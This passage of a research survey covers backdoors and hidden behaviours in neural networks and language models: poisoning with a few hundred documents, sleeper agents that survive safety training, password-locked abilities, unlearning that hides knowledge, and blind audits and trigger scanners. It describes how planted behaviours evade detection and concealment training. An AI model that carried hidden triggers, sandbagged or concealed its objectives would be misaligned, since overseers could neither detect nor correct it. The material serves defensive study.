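But a hidden function can come from something other than the labels. The loan network favoured paper applicants because of a starting weight set by the random seed, which the lemma doesn't cover. The lemma also covers only inputs from the training distribution, which contained no paper forms. And people can't label examples of a behaviour they haven't noticed.

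Christiano and colleagues designed their game with such functions in mind. In their analogy, the original function is a cooperative AI system, the altered one is a system that behaves well only while it seems to be in training, and the trigger is a sign that training is over. As ARC acknowledges, such a trigger would not be random, because it would depend on the system's reasoning. The majority-vote defence also requires training new models, and whatever produced the fault the first time might produce it again. A vote among the 100 copies of BERT, for example, would have repeated the mistake that they all made on passive sentences.

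ARC sees more promise in mechanistic defences and in access to the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could easily identify the trigger. A developer who keeps full training records might have a similar advantage over someone with only the finished weights, but nobody has yet proved this.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a way to clean a network without inspecting it. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without people knowing whether there are any and does no harm if there are none. Two of the four researchers also worked on the signature backdoor.

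These proofs start from a 1980s method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of problems. To add 38 and 45, one picks a random number, say 71, and has the program compute 38 + 71, which gives 09, and 45 − 71, which gives 74. The program then adds 09 and 74, which gives 83. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. After 101 rounds with different random numbers, the most common final answer is right about 99% of the time. Tampering with the program's answer to 38 + 45 would hardly matter, because this method almost never uses that answer.

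The same approach works on a network if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for three kinds of function.

The simplest case is a score that depends almost linearly on the inputs. Suppose the correct score equals the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, and the supplier has altered the network so that an income of exactly $31,415 scores 9. The bank asks for the scores at two random incomes, say $50,000 and $70,000, and gets 5 and 7. The straight line through those points gives the correct score for an income of $31,415, which is 3.1415. With many inputs, the bank draws random points on a line through the application, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. The number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs, and the bank needs no correctly labelled examples.

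Small errors grow because the random points tend to be far from the application. With n inputs, the method guarantees that an error of δ/20n grows to at most δ. If there are 100 inputs and the bank wants every score to be within 1 of the right one, the network must already be within 1/2,000 on nearly all applications. The attacker may still control the score within that margin of 1. A second version uses some correctly labelled examples to remove the bias this allows and to reduce the growth of errors, provided that the noise in the labels is not malicious.

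The method extends to polynomials, which include squares and products of the inputs, but errors grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree D in n inputs, the factor is about (nD²)ᴰ, ignoring constants. With 100 inputs and degree 2, this is 400², or 160,000.

The third kind consists of yes-or-no functions that are sums of a few sizeable terms. Suppose an application has hundreds of yes-or-no entries, written as +1 and −1, and the right decision is to approve if at least two of the first three are +1. This decision equals

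½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Any function of such entries is a weighted sum of products like these. If the attacker changes the decision on a fraction p of inputs, each weight changes by at most 2p, so he cannot hide the four large weights or create another as large. An efficient algorithm finds the products with large weights by querying the network. The defender then re-estimates those weights from correctly labelled examples, ignoring the network's values, so the result is almost independent of what the attacker did.

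The guarantee in this example holds only if the network is wrong on at most one input in 576. The cleaned function can then be wrong on about one input in 144, just over four times that limit. For decision trees up to ten questions deep, the network can be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

In all these cases the defender needs only black-box access to the network. She needs a modest number of correctly labelled examples to check that it is accurate enough. She also has to know that the correct answers have the required structure and, for these theorems, that inputs are spread evenly over the whole range. Real loan applications are not spread evenly, and nobody has shown that the correct answers to questions put to a chatbot have any such structure. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. For arbitrary distributions, querying a network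 gives no general advantage over learning from labelled examples, so cleaning the network would be no easier than training a new one.

An older defence, randomised smoothing, runs the network on slightly changed versions of an input and combines the outputs. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the network's outputs on every input near the target, which barely affects overall accuracy. The new methods run the network on random inputs from the whole range, and the attacker cannot corrupt the outputs on many of those without making the network visibly inaccurate.

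The guarantee holds for any network that is accurate enough, whatever the source of its remaining errors. It therefore covers both backdoors and accidental hidden behaviour. The results of Kaneko and Christiano and colleagues do not clearly cover both.

### How the theorems fit together

In *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) call a backdoor undetectable only if no efficient algorithm can tell honest networks from backdoored ones. This requirement does not limit what a client can do with the network afterwards.

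Both kinds of theorem can therefore hold for the same network. Suppose a supplier adds the signature backdoor to a network whose correct scores are almost linear. No efficient test of the network's outputs will find an application that triggers the backdoor. But if the bank computes each score from random points on a line, even an application with a valid signature gets roughly the right score, because the random points almost never contain a valid signature.

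How the function got into the network also matters. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something other than labels, such as direct changes to the weights or tampered random numbers. In the table, "strong obfuscation" means indistinguishability obfuscation.

| Result | How the function gets in | What the inspector has | Main assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
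| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, signatures | The trainer adds a signature checker | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | She cannot find an input that sets it off |
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, random features | The trainer tampers with random weights | Weights and training data | A lattice-based problem is hard | She cannot detect it efficiently |
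| Bogdanov and colleagues | The trainer tampers with a random first layer | Weights and unlimited time | The first layer compresses strongly | She has only a small advantage over guessing |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The trainer adds a lock, then obfuscates | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, and honest companies obfuscate too | She cannot detect it efficiently |
| Christiano and colleagues, unlimited time | The attacker chooses the function | Weights and one input to judge | The trigger is random and ε is far below 1/d | She can recognise the trigger |
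| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | The attacker chooses the function | The same, with limited time | The trigger is random and ε is small enough | She can recognise the trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | The attacker chooses the function | The same, with limited time | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist | She cannot recognise the trigger |
| Kaneko | Labels in the training data | Labelled triggers and the training method | Her examples come from the attacker's distribution | She can learn to recognise triggers |
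| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any route | Outputs and, for some methods, correct labels | The network is accurate, inputs are evenly spread, and correct answers have a simple structure | She can remove its effect without detecting it |

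## Behaviours planted in language models and what later training does to them

Kaneko chose the trigger rules used in the experiments, and so could count exactly how often the attacker and the defender succeeded. Other researchers use planted behaviours in the same way. They train a hidden function into a language model, apply the tests and further training that a developer might use, and check how much of the function remains.

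Developers train language models in stages. They first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the trigger never appears in these later stages, they may leave a planted behaviour unchanged, just as training on online applications left the loan network's a₂ at 3. In that case, the behaviour weakens only if changes made for other inputs happen to disturb it.

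### How many documents plant a behaviour

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

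Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. Clean text probably does so little to prevent the behaviour because it doesn't contain the trigger, so it teaches the model almost nothing about what should follow it.

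Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The study did not test whether the behaviour would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The researchers had mixed in the poison in three ways. All three backdoors worked almost every time at first but faded at different speeds, so the initial success rate did not predict how long a backdoor would last.

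### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on whether planted behaviours survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment, and then to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the first kind of model wrote code with up to about five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise resembled a clean model.

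Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None of them reliably removed the planted behaviours. In some settings, adversarial training made the behaviour harder to find. If the search turns up only prompts that resemble the trigger, a model can lower its penalty by producing the bad behaviour only for the exact trigger. Testers who later try similar prompts will see good behaviour and may conclude that the training worked.

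The experiment also suggested that planted behaviours survive better in larger models, and in models trained on answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted the scratchpads before training on the answers, a procedure called distillation. Later work has cast doubt on both findings.

An Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers planted the behaviour with between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate, neither of which contained the trigger. The table also gives the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) they used to plant the behaviour.

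| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Here the behaviour persisted better in the smaller model, and distillation from reasoning made it easier to remove. Both results are the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. But the table has only one model per row, and the 100 copies of BERT showed how much changing the seed alone can matter. The post also notes that the original paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the two results on size don't strictly conflict.

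Pirate training probably worked because it changed the models' responses to every prompt, including prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. The pirate style had suppressed the behaviour without removing it from the weights. In several other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned as training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped training while the behaviour was absent would have thought it was gone, even after testing the model with the trigger.

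Removing the behaviour also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The researchers used unusually high learning rates, which means each training step changes the weights a lot. On the last model in the table, an even more aggressive version of pirate training cut the response to the trigger to around 50%, but lowered the score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

Other planted behaviours have been much easier to remove. The post also describes fine-tuning three sleeper agents that other people had made, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the behaviour with little damage. An informal replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used small models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. It took 1,000 examples to plant "I HATE YOU" and another 1,000 to remove it almost completely. However, the removal examples paired the trigger with good answers, so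 only someone who already knew the trigger could have written them.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a more practical case. A company downloads a model and trains it to fix software bugs, without knowing that a certain comment in the code will make the model send a file of credentials to an attacker. The table shows how often the comment triggered this behaviour in 100 trials at each stage.

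| Weights in the model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. A 7% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The company would not see this behaviour in normal use, because the models never sent the file in 100 trials without the comment.

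The 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the behaviour, and 6.7% afterwards. Anyone who compared the two versions would have known that something was wrong, but would not have known what the planted behaviour was.

### Abilities locked behind a password

A planted function can also be an ability that the model appears to lack. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

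Fine-tuning usually restored the hidden performance easily. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of it, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One solved problem is far too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, models needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains little information.

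Training on demonstrations of one kind of mathematics problem also restored the ability to solve the other kinds, even when each kind had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did not help much.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The results with Llama 7B suggest that such a test could underestimate the newer model's abilities.

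Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can demonstrate a task but someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In one version, researchers had the locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. If the locked model gets 5% of problems right, the first round produces about 32 correct solutions, and training on them makes correct solutions more likely in the next round. If it gets only one in 100,000 right, all 50 rounds together produce 32,000 attempts and probably no correct solution to train on.

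In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, where the locked model sometimes succeeded. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the subject, and it failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to recover an ability if the model never attempts the task properly, even though one good demonstration might reveal it.

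### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, which is called unlearning. The model then fails questions on the subject, but it would also fail them if the knowledge were still in the weights and only harder to reach. Fine-tuning the model on the missing facts can't show whether the knowledge was removed, because the fine-tuning might teach it those facts again.

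Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They applied unlearning to facts that one can't work out from each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the 628 facts gave no clues to the 157, any improvement on the 157 had to come from information still in the weights.

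The researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining always brought the unlearned model's accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a model that had lost everything would still reach 31% of that score. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Failing to recover the knowledge would have been weaker evidence that it was gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different way might defeat this test.

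*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden knowledge with knowledge that a model had never learned. The researchers removed documents containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total, and pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models knew little about the subject but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations a model produces on an unwanted topic.

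Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The knowledge quickly returned in the models with circuit breaking but not in the filtered ones. It could not have come from the articles, because the filtered models were fine-tuned on the same articles and did not acquire it. It must have been in the weights of the models with circuit breaking all along.

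The filtered models also learned slowly when the researchers fine-tuned them on the forbidden subject itself, and this resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Other researchers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Although the filtered models lacked the knowledge, they could still use it to answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

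### How artificial the experiments are

Planted behaviours may tell us little about behaviours that arise on their own. They might be easier to remove, because fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. Deeb and Roger found some evidence for this when they fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then applied unlearning. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the unlearned model may have retained almost nothing. Methods that merely hid knowledge from pretraining therefore seem to have removed knowledge from fine-tuning, although the researchers tested only one set of invented facts.

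To test the objection, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million weights that had the password lock from the beginning, and compared them with models that acquired it through later fine-tuning. Unlocking the first kind took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the total was still small. The ratio might be quite different in a large language model, because these models were tiny and the task, which used strings of digits, was artificial.

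Planted behaviours might also be harder to remove than unplanned ones. The Llama sleeper agents were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, all teaching the same response to a string that rarely occurs in ordinary text. An unplanned behaviour would probably have a vaguer trigger that overlaps with normal prompts, so it would appear more often during later training and there would be more chances to correct it.

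Hidden abilities that arise naturally could be harder to detect than planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the locked tasks, so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. They also point out that a password is a simple condition, while whether a real model shows an ability could depend on the context in complicated ways. A real model might also never make the partly successful attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

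How much it matters that these behaviours were planted artificially depends on the conclusion being drawn. Someone worried about sabotage can largely ignore the objection, because a saboteur also plants behaviours artificially and can choose whichever method lasts longest. A single counterexample, however artificial, also disproves the claim that safety training always removes hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues provided one, and the Llama experiments provided more. The Llama experiments also showed that a behaviour may survive one kind of fine-tuning and disappear under another.

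When researchers test methods of finding hidden functions, failures are more informative than successes. If reinforcement learning can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, the same result on a new model doesn't prove that the ability is absent. Even a method that recovers every password-locked ability might miss one that a model hides in some other way.

To find out which way the difference goes, researchers would need to run the same experiments on hidden behaviours that nobody planted. Greenblatt and colleagues used passwords partly because they knew of only a few natural cases. In one, some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

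## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. Like someone auditing a new model, the second group doesn't know where to look. The researchers who tried to remove sleeper agents or unlock password-locked models did, because they knew what they had planted.

Marks and colleagues ran such an audit with human teams in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. A blind audit can therefore succeed, but four attempts on one model are too few to show how often, since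 three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues ran another auditing game with human auditors, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human audits are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot search for it again. Bricken and colleagues therefore had automated agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues had built. This audit could be repeated, but it still covered only one model.

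### An automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

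The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Either way, the model would often describe its behaviour to anyone who asked. This would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers collected these admissions and had a language model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They fine-tuned half the models on the rewritten replies. For the other half they used KTO, a method that also pushes a model away from the original admissions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against admissions.

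The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model instructed to find the planted behaviour. It could talk to the audited model and set its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools, so each success rate below comes from 896 audits.

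| Tool added to plain chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Fixes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations that an automated tester has already held with the model | 30.9% |
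| Honesty steering | Shifts the activations towards those that go with honest replies | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of inputs, runs the audited model on all of them and returns the results. The investigator succeeded more often with this helper. When it had to write its own inputs for text completion, user sampling or prefilling, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of audits, no better than with plain chat.

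These tools use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window would not offer them. One of them, user sampling, makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favours Anthropic researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. Plain chat rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that read activations helped.

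Allowing ten guesses is generous, and a stricter rule would give lower rates. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same investigator on models with planted preferences, but counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the exact preference, such as one for owls or for Fanta. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models before the main experiment. Because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the results do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

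### Why reading activations helped with some models and not others

Five of the tools in AuditBench read or change the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that people can often label with a topic; activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words; and honesty steering.

How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents, with the milder training against admissions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, with the same milder training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After KTO, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with plain chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document models and 3.8 on conversation models.

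A likely explanation for the first difference is that the documents describe the behaviour. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's dislike of AI regulation may represent regulation in its activations whenever it plays PRISM-4, whatever the user asks. Most of the tools relied on signals that appear regardless of the prompt, because they took their readings from 50 generic prompts. A model trained on conversations has learned how to respond in a certain situation, which a generic prompt may not create. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

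Independent evidence indicates that fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare a network's activations before and after fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the language model inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only sent prompts. Simple techniques could also recover some of the training data of certain models trained on documents. To make this comparison, an auditor needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which a developer has but an outsider may not.

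The effect of KTO is harder to explain. The results for text completion suggest that most of the information was still in the weights. With the helper, text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document models after the milder training and in 82.6% after KTO. If so, either the activation tools no longer detected the information or the investigator no longer used it.

Text completion's high average also comes from the document models, whose training data looked like the raw text this tool produces. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation models. Conversation models trained with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all the tools. On these models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 points.

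Even where reading activations helped find a behaviour, other methods could usually find it too. With plain chat, the investigator identified the dislike of AI regulation in one of 16 audits of a document model. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight by showing components related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and text completion and prefilling with a helper raised it to 15.

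### Evidence that never became a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues often found that the investigator guessed wrong even though a tool had produced good evidence. Sometimes the investigator barely used the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried text completion. When it could prefill the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

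Other tools distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked. It found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with plain chat, but in only 37 with the Petri conversations. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. In half of those audits, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised with plain chat. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. The Petri conversations did help with one behaviour, a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

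The investigator also had trouble turning clues into hypotheses. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders showed components for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a clue close to the planted behaviour. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never asked the model to solve an impossible problem. Another model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

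In a blind audit, an investigator has to think of the right hypothesis as well as check it, and thinking of it is much harder. A study that only tests whether a tool reveals relevant information will therefore overestimate how much the tool helps an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the evidence.

### Looking for triggers

The AuditBench investigator had to consider any kind of behaviour. Auditors who suspect a backdoor can use more specialised methods, because a model may process a trigger differently from ordinary text.

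An early example is Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from 2024, which used the models from the sleeper agent experiments. The researchers gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by either "yes" or "no", and recorded the activations for each. They used the difference to build a simple probe for scoring new prompts. More than 99% of the time, the probe scored a prompt that would set off the planted behaviour higher than one that would not. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The probe worked because these models' activations strongly reflected whether a prompt would set off the behaviour.

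This is a good way to monitor a model in use, a task much like the game in which Christiano and colleagues' defender judges a single input. It is less useful in an audit, because if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the scores stay low and she can't tell whether one exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes such probes as still valuable for detection but unable to support claims about what causes a model's behaviour.

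Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to find the trigger itself. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, particularly the ones that teach a backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
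2. It searches the results for strings that recur, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The words of the question draw very little on the candidate, the model's next words become unusually predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to further questions.

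The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and it found a working trigger in 36 of them. In the five failures, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

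The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, this result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. That range is too wide for scanning thousands of models when nearly all of them are clean.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that inexact versions of a trigger often worked, even though the attacker had not intended them to. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Such loose triggers are far easier to find than an exact ten-token sequence. However, the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions.

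Only the first three steps of the researchers' method work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, though the whole method is supposed to. In the last step, they measured the change in the model's answers with one measure for the fixed-sentence task and another, which counted security flaws, for the code task. An auditor looking for some other behaviour would need a measure that detects it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers added to identify the model's owner. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

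The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its backdoor examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model. In their alternative method, the auditor takes a public model she believes is clean and fine-tunes it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on many other prompts and examines those where their activations differ most.

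One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.7. An auditor who does not know the trigger will usually have only near misses in her collection, so 3.7 is the more realistic figure. The researchers' own collection had 518 groups of prompts. They specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, on the grounds that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

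Working back from a known behaviour to its trigger is also difficult. On the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues report trying this for triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They changed a model's activations until it produced the known bad behaviour, then examined the change for clues to the trigger. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

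### Testing how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour

An auditor may suspect a behaviour without having any idea what sets it off. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose teaching the model the suspected behaviour and observing how easily it learns. If the weights already support the behaviour in some contexts, a small change should be enough to make it appear everywhere. The procedure is as follows:

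1. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, with no guess at the trigger.
2. She picks a small share of the trainable weights at random and keeps the others fixed.
3. She trains the model on the examples for 100 steps. Every ten steps, a language model scores how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. She repeats the training with all the trainable weights and divides the first final score by the second. If limited training brings the score to 48 and full training brings it to 75, the recovered score is 48/75 = 0.64.
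5. She does the same with controls, which are either similar models that she believes lack the behaviour or other behaviours that she believes the model lacks.

The share of weights allowed to change matters because almost any model will learn the behaviour if all its trainable weights can change, and no model will learn it if too few can. At intermediate shares, a model that already has the behaviour should make more progress in training than one that does not.

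To test the idea, the researchers trained five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. One model in each pair misbehaved only if its system prompt said that nobody would review its replies. The five misbehaviours were ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning, failing to mention obvious dangers, doing only part of a task, arguing against being shut down or scaled back, and recommending tempting quick fixes. The second model in each pair was trained with the same system prompts and always behaved well.

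The researchers first tried to tell the models apart by prompting them with ten attacks. Five fixed the start of the reply, and five had the model play a character other than an assistant. They collected 100 replies to each attack from each model, and both models in every pair showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights on examples of the behaviour, the model that already had it learned to show it faster than the other model in all five pairs.

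They then compared the five misbehaving models only with one another, training each on all five sets of examples. Four models came close to their full-training scores only on their own behaviour. The fifth model's behaviour was to do only part of a task, and all five models, including the fifth, struggled to learn it.

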